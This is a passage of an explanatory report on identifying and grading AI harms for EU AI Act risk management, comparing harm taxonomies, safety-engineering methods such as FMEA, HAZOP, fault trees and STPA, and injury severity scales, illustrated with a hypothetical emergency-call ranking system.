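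*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) avoids this problem by recording the failure, the harm and the harmed party separately for each of 499 incidents. A developer could do the same with three columns in a spreadsheet.

Even categories of the same kind can overlap. Irigoyen and colleagues reproduce a list of systemic risks in which "discrimination" and "fundamental rights" are separate entries, although freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the MIT repository's entries into the seven domains, and the results matched the repository's own labels 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were not clear errors. For example, one entry describes an ideal system that somebody uses for a purpose its creators did not intend. The repository lists it under system failures,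 while the language model classified it as malicious use, and either seems reasonable.

People may disagree just as often. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether users outside their team would sort new risks consistently.

### One wrongful fraud flag under three lists

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to score claimants for possible fraud. The system wrongly flags a woman whose income varies because she works irregular shifts. A caseworker trusts the score and suspends her benefits for three months, and she falls behind on her rent. The system makes this mistake more often with claimants who, like her, were born abroad.

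| List | Most likely category | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | Unequal performance across groups | The system's error rates for different groups |
| Shelby and colleagues | Allocative harm (opportunity loss) | Whether the claimant belongs to a marginalised group |
| OECD | Incident (violation of rights) | Whether the office stopped the payments, and whether this violated her rights |

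The event could reasonably be classified under at least three other subdomains of the MIT taxonomy: unfair discrimination, lack of robustness, and overreliance, the last because the caseworker trusted the score. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a risk can span several subdomains, but they filed each entry under the most relevant one. In the causal taxonomy, the event is unintentional and happens after deployment. Its cause is probably "other", the label for harm that arises from people and AI systems together.

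Shelby and colleagues cite a nearly identical case. Their examples of opportunity loss, one of their two types of allocative harm, include systems that wrongfully deny welfare benefits to people of colour. The lost income is also an economic loss, the other type. But they define allocative harm as withholding resources from historically marginalised groups, so a claimant from the majority who lost her benefits through the same error would not clearly fit, even though she would be just as short of money.

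The OECD classifies events mainly by their outcome. If the caseworker had spotted the mistake before stopping the payments, the event would probably have been a hazard rather than an incident. The MIT category would have stayed the same, because it describes a risk whether or not it has harmed anyone.

The MLCommons list has no category for this event because its categories describe text that a chatbot might write, rather than outputs such as a fraud score.

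None of the three classifications identifies the specific rights involved. A lawyer working from the EU Charter would consider the rights to social assistance, non-discrimination, protection of personal data and, if the woman had no way to contest the decision, an effective remedy. The categories also don't show how serious three months without benefits is, so a provider has to work out both the rights and the severity for itself.

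### How often rights, life and health appear

Of the documents that Slattery and colleagues coded, 63% mention unfair discrimination, 56% mention compromise of privacy, and 34% mention loss of human agency and autonomy. Only 16% mention unequal performance across groups, the problem that callers with limited command of the language face in the emergency-call example. Many other Charter rights, such as the right to a fair trial, have no subdomain of their own, so the counts don't measure how often the documents mention them.

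No comparable figure exists for life and health, because the domain taxonomy has no category for them. When sorting incidents, Mylius found that the taxonomy had nowhere to put physical harm, including loss of life, or financial loss and damage to property. The current version, with 24 subdomains, still has no category for these harms. The four deaths and permanent injuries a year in the emergency-call example would be classified under a category such as "lack of capability or robustness". Shelby and colleagues' five main types don't include injury or death either.

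Researchers do consider physical harm. Slattery and colleagues left out lists that cover only one sector, and injuries to patients are more likely to appear in those. They suggest that people working on medical diagnostics, for example, might do better with a specialised list. Physical harm is also not rare in practice. In a small sample that the AI Incident Database labelled by type of harm, 17 incidents involved physical health or safety, 18 psychological harm and 16 civil liberties.

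Mylius filled the gap with ten categories based on a list from CSET. They include physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment, privacy infringement and violations of human or civil rights. For a provider working under Article 9, these are probably a better starting point than the MIT domains, because most describe what happens to people rather than what goes wrong in the system.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harms, such as injuries and lost money, from intangible ones, such as violations of rights, and says tangible harms are easier to detect. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that people identify intangible harms less consistently because interpretations of privacy, fairness and rights vary widely. Any incident record is therefore likely to undercount violations of rights, whichever taxonomy its editors use.

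Fraud and manipulation are also poorly covered. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers describe when they publish models with those in an earlier version of the MIT repository. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias, while researchers concentrated on wider effects on society. Both paid little attention to people who use AI to cheat or manipulate others. Rao and colleagues suspect the reason is that these harms depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

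### Do lists narrow the search?

Critics of checklists worry that a team will look only for the harms on the list. Shelby and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, warning that a taxonomy can hinder practitioners' imagination and divert attention from other harms. Lists can also lag behind new harms, because experts need time to compile them and rely largely on published work. A new kind of harm may therefore affect many people before a list includes it.

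Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, tried to find out what expert lists overlook. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from these posts, without consulting existing taxonomies. They report that it reliably covers the risks experts had defined and also contains more specific harms, including distinct kinds of privacy violation. The harms that changed over the 18 months include grief at losing an AI companion when a company discontinues it, and trouble at work after employers adopt AI too early.

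The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. In a sample the team checked, about three in ten of the posts the model had selected were not about AI harms, and the team relied on a later step to remove such posts. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. A claimant who has lost her benefits, or a caller who struggles with the local language, is probably less likely to post there, and expert lists could easily miss the same people.

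Still, the study on balance supports the expert lists. Posters who had never seen a taxonomy mostly described harms that experts had already listed. Their additions were largely finer distinctions and newer products.

Without a list, developers often hardly look for risks at all. Rao and colleagues examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside AI models on the platform Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of these sections contained only the unfilled default template. Many of these developers are hobbyists with no legal duty to assess risks, so a provider under the AI Act should do better.

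A list works best as the minimum set of harms for a team to consider. It includes harms that other people have already found, and the team then has to look for those specific to its own system. The list may also have legal weight. Article 9 covers "known" risks, and a provider would struggle to argue that a harm was unknown if it had been on a free public list for years. But a harm can be reasonably foreseeable without being on any list.

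The order of work probably matters too. If team members write down their own ideas before opening a taxonomy, its categories can't limit what they think of, and they can still use it afterwards to catch what they missed.

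## How do developers find the possible harms of a particular system?

To find the harms its system could cause, a provider has to study the system, the people who use it and the conditions in which they use it. Safety engineers have methods for this that are decades older than modern AI, and researchers have begun to try them on machine learning. Teams using different methods examine different things, so the harms they find depend partly on the method they choose.

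### Where to start

The CEN-CENELEC draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, puts the work in this order:

1. the intended purpose
2. reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. the characteristics of the system that relate to risks
4. hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations

Each step builds on the one before it. The provider of the emergency-call system first writes down that the software ranks calls for dispatchers to review, so that it can then say what would count as misuse. Under the draft's notes, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and the provider has to consider all types of relevant users. For example, dispatchers misuse the system unintentionally if they are too busy to review the rankings, while a manager misuses it intentionally by telling them to send no ambulances to low-ranked callers.

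The characteristics then suggest where to look for hazards. This software processes speech over phone lines of varying quality, so it could misunderstand people. It also handles people's health information, which it could expose.

According to VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary by a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, the provider also looks for risks from the system's surroundings and assesses possible effects on fundamental rights at the same time. The provider therefore shouldn't leave those effects for a lawyer to assess after the safety analysis is finished.

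Finding the hazards is the hardest part, because the team has to imagine events that haven't happened. Engineers have several methods that make this depend less on inspiration.

### Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the parts of a system and asks how each could fail. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the US military described the method in a 1949 procedure, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

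The team first lists every function of the system, or every step of a process. It then looks for the ways each one could fail, called *failure modes*. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) uses four prompts for this: the function may not work at all, work only partly, do too much, or do something unintended. For each failure mode, the team writes down the effect, the cause and any control that could detect the failure.

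Suppose the call-ranking software detects the caller's language, transcribes the call, scores its urgency and sorts the queue. Part of its FMEA might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect language | Picks the wrong language | The transcript is nonsense and the call ranks too low | The caller switches between languages | A dispatcher notices the nonsense |
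| Transcribe | Misses some words | A heart attack ranks too low | Too little accented speech in the training data | A dispatcher reviews the ranking |
| Score urgency | Scores minor calls as urgent | Serious cases wait longer | The developer set the threshold too low | A dispatcher moves minor calls down |
| Sort queue | Stops updating | Dispatchers work from an old list | Server fault | An alarm goes off |

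The team also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it is likely to occur, and for how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number*:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

If the team gave the missed words scores of 9, 5 and 4, the number would be 180. A frozen queue that sets off an alarm at once might get 9, 2 and 1, which gives 18. The team would therefore work on the missed words first. The number only helps the team rank failures that somebody has already thought of.

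FMEA is good at making people look at the dull parts of a system. Language detection has its own row here, though probably nobody would bring it up in an open discussion of emergency calls.

The table's last column lists dispatchers in three of the four rows, each time as a safeguard against the software's mistakes, but no row covers what might lead a dispatcher to accept a wrong ranking. A team could add "review the ranking" as a separate step, and Rismani and colleagues did include steps that people perform, but the team would still be examining one step at a time. Practitioners whom Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* also said that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people and a machine learning system interact.

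### Guide words (HAZOP)

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its intended operation. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s for process plants. The team divides the plant into sections and states what each section should do. It then combines each statement with a fixed set of guide words to produce deviations, such as "no flow", "more pressure" or "reverse flow". If a deviation could realistically occur, the team records its causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards.

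The same words work on information. The intention in the emergency-call example might be "the system gives each call an urgency ranking within seconds".

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The call gets no ranking |
| Late | The ranking appears after the last free ambulance has left |
| Part of | The caller describes two injured people and the system ranks only one |
| As well as | The system also transcribes a television in the background |
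| Other than | The call gets another call's ranking |

The two injured people would be easy to overlook in an FMEA because the software handles the call exactly as its developer planned, and the developer assumed each call would involve one patient.

HAZOP depends on a clear statement of what should happen. An engineer can state the correct pressure in a pipe, but doctors may disagree about how to rank a call, and no developer of a machine learning model writes down the right output for every possible input. The method is therefore probably more useful for examining the information that flows into and out of a model than for examining the model itself.

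### Fault trees

With a *fault tree*, a team works backward from one bad outcome. The team writes the outcome at the top and asks what could cause it. It joins the causes with AND if all of them are necessary, or with OR if any one is enough. It then breaks down each cause in the same way until it reaches events that it can prevent or whose probability it can estimate.

In the emergency-call example, the outcome could be "a delayed ambulance leads to death or permanent injury". It requires three events, joined by AND: the system ranks a life-threatening call too low, no dispatcher corrects it, and the delay causes death or permanent injury. Under the first event, the team would list alternative causes, such as missed words or the wrong language, joined by OR. The team multiplies the probabilities of events joined by AND, estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier events have already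 happened. Here this again gives 1 in 2,000 life-threatening calls. For rare events joined by OR, the team can add the probabilities to get an approximate total.

The drawing shows clearly that the dispatcher is the only safeguard between a software error and a wrongly delayed ambulance. But it can also lead a team to overlook that one cause can defeat two safeguards at once. A bad phone line or an unfamiliar accent, for example, can confuse both the model and the dispatcher. If dispatchers corrected only half of the errors for callers with limited command of the language, instead of three quarters, two of these callers a year would die or suffer permanent injury instead of one, and their risk would rise from 1 in 800 to 1 in 400. A team that used the average correction rate for all callers would miss this increase.

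A fault tree also covers only the outcome at the top. The team needs a second tree for unequal service and a third for leaked recordings, and it won't draw a tree for a harm it hasn't thought of, so the method is better for explaining a known harm than for discovering a new one. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, Critch and Russell have used fault trees to explore who could be accountable for AI risks to society as a whole and where someone could intervene.

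### System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)

All three of these methods start from something that goes wrong, but people can also be harmed when nothing has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even if every component in a control loop operates properly.

For example, suppose a woman calls at 9:00 with stomach pain. The software correctly ranks her call as moderately urgent, and a dispatcher reviews the ranking. By 9:20 she is bleeding internally, but her ranking stays the same because the developer designed the software to rank each call once and the manual requires only one review. She waits in the wrong place in the queue even though the software and the dispatcher both did what they were supposed to do.

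System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for such cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the ideas behind it in the early 2000s and later wrote a handbook on the method with John Thomas. STPA is based on the view that accidents result from inadequate control rather than from a chain of component failures (*RL-STPA*, 2026). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted the method to AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024).

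**Losses and hazards.** The team first asks what the people involved value and could lose. In the emergency-call example, this includes life and health, equal service and privacy. Rismani and colleagues advise listing four to six losses and never more than ten. The team then looks for *hazards*, which in STPA are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One example is "An urgent call waits and nobody is aware of it." The product safety term for this is "hazardous situation", so a team that uses both methods has to translate between their terms.

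**The control structure.** The team then draws a diagram of who controls what, with downward arrows for *control actions* and upward arrows for feedback. The ambulance service sets targets for dispatchers, who reorder the queue, send ambulances and hear back from the crews. The software is harder to place. Rismani and colleagues found that a medical alert system effectively controls doctors if their hospital requires them to follow it. Likewise, the ranking is only advice if dispatchers are free to change it, but it is close to an order if they need a supervisor's permission.

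**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the team considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. These are some results for the dispatcher:

| What is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not acting | Leaves a heart attack low in the queue because the software ranked it there |
| Acting | Moves up a caller who is shouting, ahead of one who can barely breathe |
| Acting too early or too late | Corrects a ranking just after the last free ambulance has left |
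| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Stops checking on the woman with stomach pain |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team asks why each of these might happen. A dispatcher could trust a low ranking because they believe the software understands all callers equally well. The hospital may never tell the control room which low-ranked callers died, so dispatchers cannot learn when to doubt a ranking. Or the service may judge dispatchers by how quickly they handle calls, which discourages them from questioning a ranking. Rismani and colleagues add a type of scenario that arises with AI, in which a system changes faster than its safeguards. If the provider retrains the model, dispatchers may keep watching for the old version's mistakes.

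These explanations suggest fixes that nobody would find by studying the model alone. The provider could flag rankings based on poor transcripts, and the service could arrange for hospitals to report back.

One of the systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed resembles the emergency-call example. It is a Dutch project to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. They note that a baby could die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much, even if an audit of the model for accuracy or fairness found nothing wrong.

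STPA also has gaps. Rismani and colleagues recommend including only three or four controllers and controlled processes in a first diagram. The call-ranking software is then a single box, which doesn't show the faulty language detection found in the FMEA. The team might find that fault by asking why a ranking was wrong, but the method has no step that leads directly to it. The diagram's arrows also don't always fit relations between people. For example, two dispatchers who discuss a difficult call are not controlling each other.

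STPA is also slow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and says it needs experts, which is one reason engineers mainly use it in fields such as aviation. Because analysts assume the worst case, they learn what could happen but not how often, so a provider still has to estimate the probabilities for Article 9.

A sensible provider of the emergency-call system would use FMEA on the software and STPA on the control room. If it had time for only one, STPA would probably be better, because whether an error causes a delay depends on the dispatchers.

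### Asking the people affected

An STPA team has to know what people value, and engineers can guess wrong, so the provider could ask dispatchers, paramedics, patients and groups that represent immigrants or people with speech impairments.

They might describe harms that no analysis of the software would reveal. Some people may not call because they expect a machine won't understand them or fear the police will hear the recording. The error rates cover only calls that were made, so they exclude these people. Dispatchers could tell the provider that nobody has time to review anything on Saturday nights.

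Before analysing an image generator for their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models. The artists said they cared about creativity, their own reputation, and whether all kinds of artists could use the tool. The researchers turned these values into losses to prevent. This gave them a reason to look for failures that would shut some artists out, which an engineer who only wanted sharp images might not have done.

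Consulting communities takes time and money. Practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' 2022 interviews were eager to involve communities but did so only when they had the resources. One product manager explained that a company has to find people with the right expertise and teach them about the project before they can help. Another practitioner worried that the team was "imposing an American lens" on products for the whole world.

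People also cannot report what they never notice. A caller who waited 20 minutes knows that the ambulance was late, but not that the software ranked the call too low. Consultation therefore works best for harms that people experience directly, such as humiliation, fear or being unable to use a service. The provider can find hidden unfairness by comparing error rates between groups.

### Adversarial testing

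In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers of the call-ranking software could play it recordings with strong accents, bad connections and callers who whisper because an attacker is in the next room. They could also exaggerate a sprained ankle to see whether the software ranks the call too high.

Unlike a workshop, a test produces actual failures. It can uncover mistakes that nobody predicted, and gives the provider a first idea of which kinds of caller are worst affected. Testers can miss a lot too, when their dataset contains only the problems they could imagine. In the 2022 interviews, a research manager described having a month to create a test dataset and having to "sit down and think about all the keywords" that might go wrong.

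Practitioners also told Rismani and colleagues that quantitative tests cannot capture harms that are diffuse or take a long time to appear. For example, after two years with the software, dispatchers might have lost the habit of judging calls for themselves, which an afternoon of test calls would not reveal. The provider could learn more about how readily dispatchers trust a low ranking by running the tests in a mock control room, with real dispatchers and a few deliberately wrong rankings.

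### Trials of the engineering methods

In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies. They spent about five minutes introducing each method, FMEA and STPA, and ten minutes discussing it. The practitioners strongly agreed that both would bring useful structure to their work. These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and nobody had tried either method on a real product. The study therefore provides evidence that the methods appeal to practitioners, but little evidence about whether they find more harms.

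The 2023 study is more informative because the researchers carried out the analyses. They applied both methods to a text-to-image product (software that turns a written description into a picture) at three stages of its development and use.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
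| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The identical totals don't show that the methods are equally good, because a failure mode is different from an unsafe control action and the researchers did not try to list all of either.

With both methods, Rismani and colleagues found that a filter for non-English text could also delete new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool might be unable to draw what artists from these groups ask for. The researchers had not seen this problem in the literature. They noticed only with STPA that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. An FMEA of the filters would not reveal this hazard, because it arises between the two teams.

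The lead author did all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and could have carried ideas from one method to the other. A better comparison would assign each method to a separate team. The researchers checked their results against published work, but they admit that full validation is hard because most of the predicted failures have not occurred.

Researchers have since used STPA on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to a published argument for the safety of such a model and reports that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the evidence is one worked example, without a comparison between analysts who used the method and analysts who did not. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also applies STPA. One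 of its requirements is that safeguards always match what a model can do, which is hard to ensure if the model's abilities are uncertain.

### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can list possible harms within seconds, and several tools use them for this. AHA! generates short fictional examples of how a system could harm different people, as *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) and other papers describe. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.)

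Farsight is a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts. It shows them news articles about related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms, all of which they can edit. *Farsight* (2024) reports that, in a study of 42 such developers, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. A tool that only supplied its own list might not have this effect. The developers also said that Farsight encouraged them to think about end users and to look beyond immediate harms.

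A newer tool, RiskLens, looks for past incidents that could recur in a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 incidents and trained a model to rank them by relevance, using the text as well as features such as the technology and the field of application. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens picked an incident in which users of a chatbot could read other people's private conversations. A simpler program that only compared texts picked a dispute about the images used to train an art generator. The chatbot incident is more useful to the makers of a wallet, although it comes from a different industry.

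The language model GPT-4o compared the two programs' suggestions for 50 products and rated those of RiskLens better in 212 of 246 cases, or 86%. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores on which the researchers trained RiskLens, so RiskLens had been trained to match the judgments of the model that evaluated it. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is reassuring, though somebody outside the project would have been a more independent judge.

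Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks and to revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But the study had no control group, and people would probably rate a plan higher after spending another hour on it, even without a new tool.

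*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without AI in ten workshops, with 54 people in total. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion and four discussed a system that helps to allocate donated kidneys. In half of the workshops, the team could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help with sorting ideas. Afterwards, people who worked in law or AI engineering and had not taken part in the workshops rated each risk.

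| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 20% more risks, and the raters found these risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney system, the differences in the table could be due to chance, though the raters found the risks from the teams with AI more specific to that use. The raters were not required to have medical training, so they may not have recognised an important medical risk.

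The risk counts come from very few teams. For the chatbot, three teams worked with AI and three without, and for the kidney case, two worked with AI and two without. One talkative team could therefore account for much of the difference. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current tool might help more in the kidney case.

Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about long-term effects and whole systems, whereas the AI mostly suggested failures of the model. A team that relied on such a tool for the emergency-call system might therefore get many versions of "misunderstands the caller" and nothing about dispatchers losing their skills. Some participants also became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short. Several teams preferred to develop their own ideas before using the tool,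 which seems wise for the same reason that a team should think for itself before opening a taxonomy.

### Estimating what a team has missed

A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. One team could list only three hazards and include the one that later kills people. Another could split "misses some words" into ten rows, one for each symptom, without learning anything new.

Researchers have measured the number of risks listed, outsiders' opinions of them, users' confidence and a language model's preferences. Neither of the 2026 trials compared a list of risks with the harms the system later caused. Govers and colleagues could not have done so because their systems were hypothetical. Nor could the classroom study in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), in which teams filled in one of three assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The paper concludes that such forms could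 help people imagine harms.

Researchers could instead test the methods on past cases. They could give teams a description of a real system as it was before release, then count how many of the documented harms each team predicts. The participants would have to be unfamiliar with the case, and the training data of any language model they used would have to exclude it. This would be hard to ensure if the incident was in the news.

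A provider can't wait for such studies, but it can have two teams analyse the same system separately. Rismani and colleagues recommend this for STPA because the results depend so much on the analyst. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, and $m$ of these are on both lists, the estimated total is

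$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 30 hazards in the emergency-call system and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is then 60. Together the teams have found 42, so about 18 remain unfound.

The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Some hazards are hard for anyone to imagine, and two teams of engineers from the same office would produce similar lists, which would make the estimate too low. The check is more useful if the teams have little in common, such as when engineers do an FMEA while dispatchers and former patients help with an STPA. Even then, both lists will omit any hazard that nobody in either group could imagine.

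## How is harm to life and health graded?

A list of possible harms usually mixes deaths with minor annoyances, so the team next grades each harm by severity. For injuries and illnesses, it can borrow scales from engineers who make medical devices, cars and weapons. These scales work well for a broken leg but less well for a harm that AI developers may have to grade, such as a person becoming depressed over months of talking to a chatbot.

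### Three inherited scales

ISO's (2020) guidance on ISO 14971, the medical device standard, gives two example scales for grading harm, one with five levels and one with three. Manufacturers choose their own levels and must justify them. ISO 26262, which car makers use for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has four classes of injury. The US military uses MIL-STD-882E, which has four categories, according to a presentation from NDIA, a defence industry association. Anyone who follows MIL-STD-882E must also assess hazards from AI and autonomy, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US military procurement.

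| Scale | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO guidance, five levels | Catastrophic | Death |
| | Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury |
| | Serious | Injury or impairment that requires medical or surgical intervention |
| | Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that requires no such intervention |
| | Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| ISO guidance, three levels | Significant | Death, or loss of function or structure |
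| | Moderate | Reversible or minor injury |
| | Negligible | Slight injury or none |
| ISO 26262 | S3 | Fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with survival uncertain |
| | S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable |
| | S1 | Light and moderate injuries |
| | S0 | No injuries |
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability |
| | Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital |
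| | Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day |
| | Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day |

MIL-STD-882E also grades environmental damage and financial loss. It classes a loss of $10 million as "catastrophic", the same category as a death. A provider under the AI Act would have to leave out financial loss, because financial loss alone is not a harm under the CEN-CENELEC definition.

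### One injury, several grades

The Johner Institute asks whether it is worse for a patient to have a permanently stiff knee or to spend a short time in mortal danger and recover completely. The answer depends on the scale. These are the most likely grades for four injuries:

| Injury | ISO, five levels | ISO, three levels | ISO 26262 | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, full recovery | Serious | Moderate | S3 | Marginal |
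| Loss of a thumb | Critical | Significant | S1 | Critical |
| Permanent total disability | Critical | Significant | Depends on the threat to life | Catastrophic |
| Death | Catastrophic | Significant | S3 | Catastrophic |

The cardiac arrest ranks above the lost thumb in ISO 26262, the car makers' standard, and below it on every other scale. ISO 26262 grades mainly by the immediate threat to life, while the other scales give more weight to the injury's lasting effects. A team therefore can't convert grades between scales by matching the names of the levels.

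The five-level ISO scale is probably the best starting point for a system that affects patients, because it separates death from disability. It is still coarse, since a lost thumb and total paralysis both count as "critical".

The Johner Institute suggests defining each level by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person died, needed intensive care, or has a disability above a chosen percentage. German officials already publish such percentages, with the loss of a thumb counted as 25% and severe brain damage as 90–100%. A team that drew a line at 50% would put the two at different levels. Clear yes-or-no questions help different people reach the same grade years apart, which words like "severe" do not.

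### Why severity comes before probability

ISO's guidance has an example of a medical device with damaged wiring under its cover. The probability that a user opens the cover and faces a live wire is 1 in 100,000. A user in that situation has a 10% chance of discomfort, a 1% chance of a burn and a 0.1% chance of death:

$$P(\text{discomfort}) = 10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

$$P(\text{burn}) = 10^{-5} \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}$$

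$$P(\text{death}) = 10^{-5} \times 0.001 = 10^{-8}$$

The likelihood of harm depends on the type of harm and its severity, so the team has to specify both before it can estimate a probability.

Grading severity first also makes it harder to count probability twice. A team that knows deaths are rare might grade the outcome as "serious" instead of "catastrophic" and then multiply by a low probability as well. ISO recommends keeping probability out of the severity levels, and the Johner Institute rejects level names such as "potentially fatal" for the same reason. ISO 26262 departs from this rule by using "survival probable" in its severity classes. That is defensible in a standard for crashes, where the same injury kills some people and not others, but a team that borrows the classes should not lower its risk estimate again for the chance of survival.

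ISO includes software failure among the events whose probability is difficult to estimate. A team without an estimate has to evaluate the risk by severity alone, and many developers of new AI systems will be in this position before release.

### The worst outcome or the typical one

Many teams give each hazard one row in a table and one severity grade. They then have to choose whether to grade the typical outcome or the *worst credible outcome*, meaning the worst that could realistically happen.

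Grading a hazard by either its typical result or its worst result can mislead. Touching the live wire typically causes a jolt, and a team that grades only the jolt ignores the risk of death. If the team grades only the death, nearly every electrical hazard becomes "catastrophic" and the grades no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. The team may also pair the death with the 10% chance of feeling a shock, which would overstate the risk of death a hundredfold.

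It is better to give each outcome its own row, with its own severity and probability. ISO points out that scenarios other than the most severe or most probable can also be relevant. Adding rows takes little time once the team has worked out the sequence of events. If the team has room for only one row, the worst credible outcome is the safer choice, provided that the row uses the probability of that outcome.

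In the emergency-call example, 24 life-threatening calls a year stay too low in the queue. Twenty of these callers survive without permanent injury, and four die or are permanently injured. A team that graded the harm by its typical outcome would miss those four.

### Harms that fit the scales badly

None of the definitions in the table mentions psychological harm. A team can grade depression as "serious" on the five-level scale if it requires medical treatment, or as "marginal" on the military scale if the person misses work. But many people with depression never see a doctor, and an assessor who looks for treatment records will grade their illness too low. ISO 26262 is almost useless for psychological harm because it grades physical injuries, and a person can be very ill without one.

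Psychological harm is better graded by what the person can no longer do. In its draft guidance on incident reporting, discussed below, the European Commission treats a psychological disease as serious if it keeps someone from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. An assessor can ask whether the person still works, sleeps and looks after their children.

**Delayed and cumulative harm.** The Johner Institute describes harm as a curve over time and asks whether to grade its highest point, its duration or the area under it. If $h(t)$ is the share of full health that a person lacks at time $t$, the highest point and the area are

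$$\text{peak} = \max_t h(t), \qquad \text{total} = \int h(t)\,dt$$

Suppose a patient spends ten days in intensive care and then recovers. The peak is close to 100% and the total is about ten days of lost health. Someone who loses a thumb and lives another 40 years has a peak of perhaps 25% after the wound heals, but a total of ten years. (The German percentages were not meant for this kind of sum, so it only illustrates the difference.)

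The Johner Institute asks whether two months of life count the same for a patient with six months left as for one with ten years. A provider that graded deaths by the total years of life lost would rate its system as safer if the callers it failed were old. The ISO scale avoids this problem because it grades every death as "catastrophic".

A team that grades one event at a time can miss cumulative harm entirely. For example, a man might talk to a chatbot every evening, with no single conversation doing him more than negligible harm, and after a year have stopped seeing his friends and be unable to sleep without the chatbot. To count this harm, the team would have to grade his condition after a stated period of use, such as a year of daily conversations.

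**Small harms to very many people.** If an AI system keeps a million people awake for a night, each of them suffers a "negligible" harm. Among the scales above, only MIL-STD-882E grades harm partly by the number of people affected, and only when at least three may need hospital treatment. If a team adds up the sleepless nights, enough of them will outweigh a death, which many people would reject, but if it doesn't, a million count for no more than one. The Johner Institute advises against scales that force a choice between, say, two injured people and one dead person. The simplest solution is to record the number of people separately from the severity, so that whoever decides about the system sees both.

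### Conversations about suicide

Chatbots raise all of these difficulties at once. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

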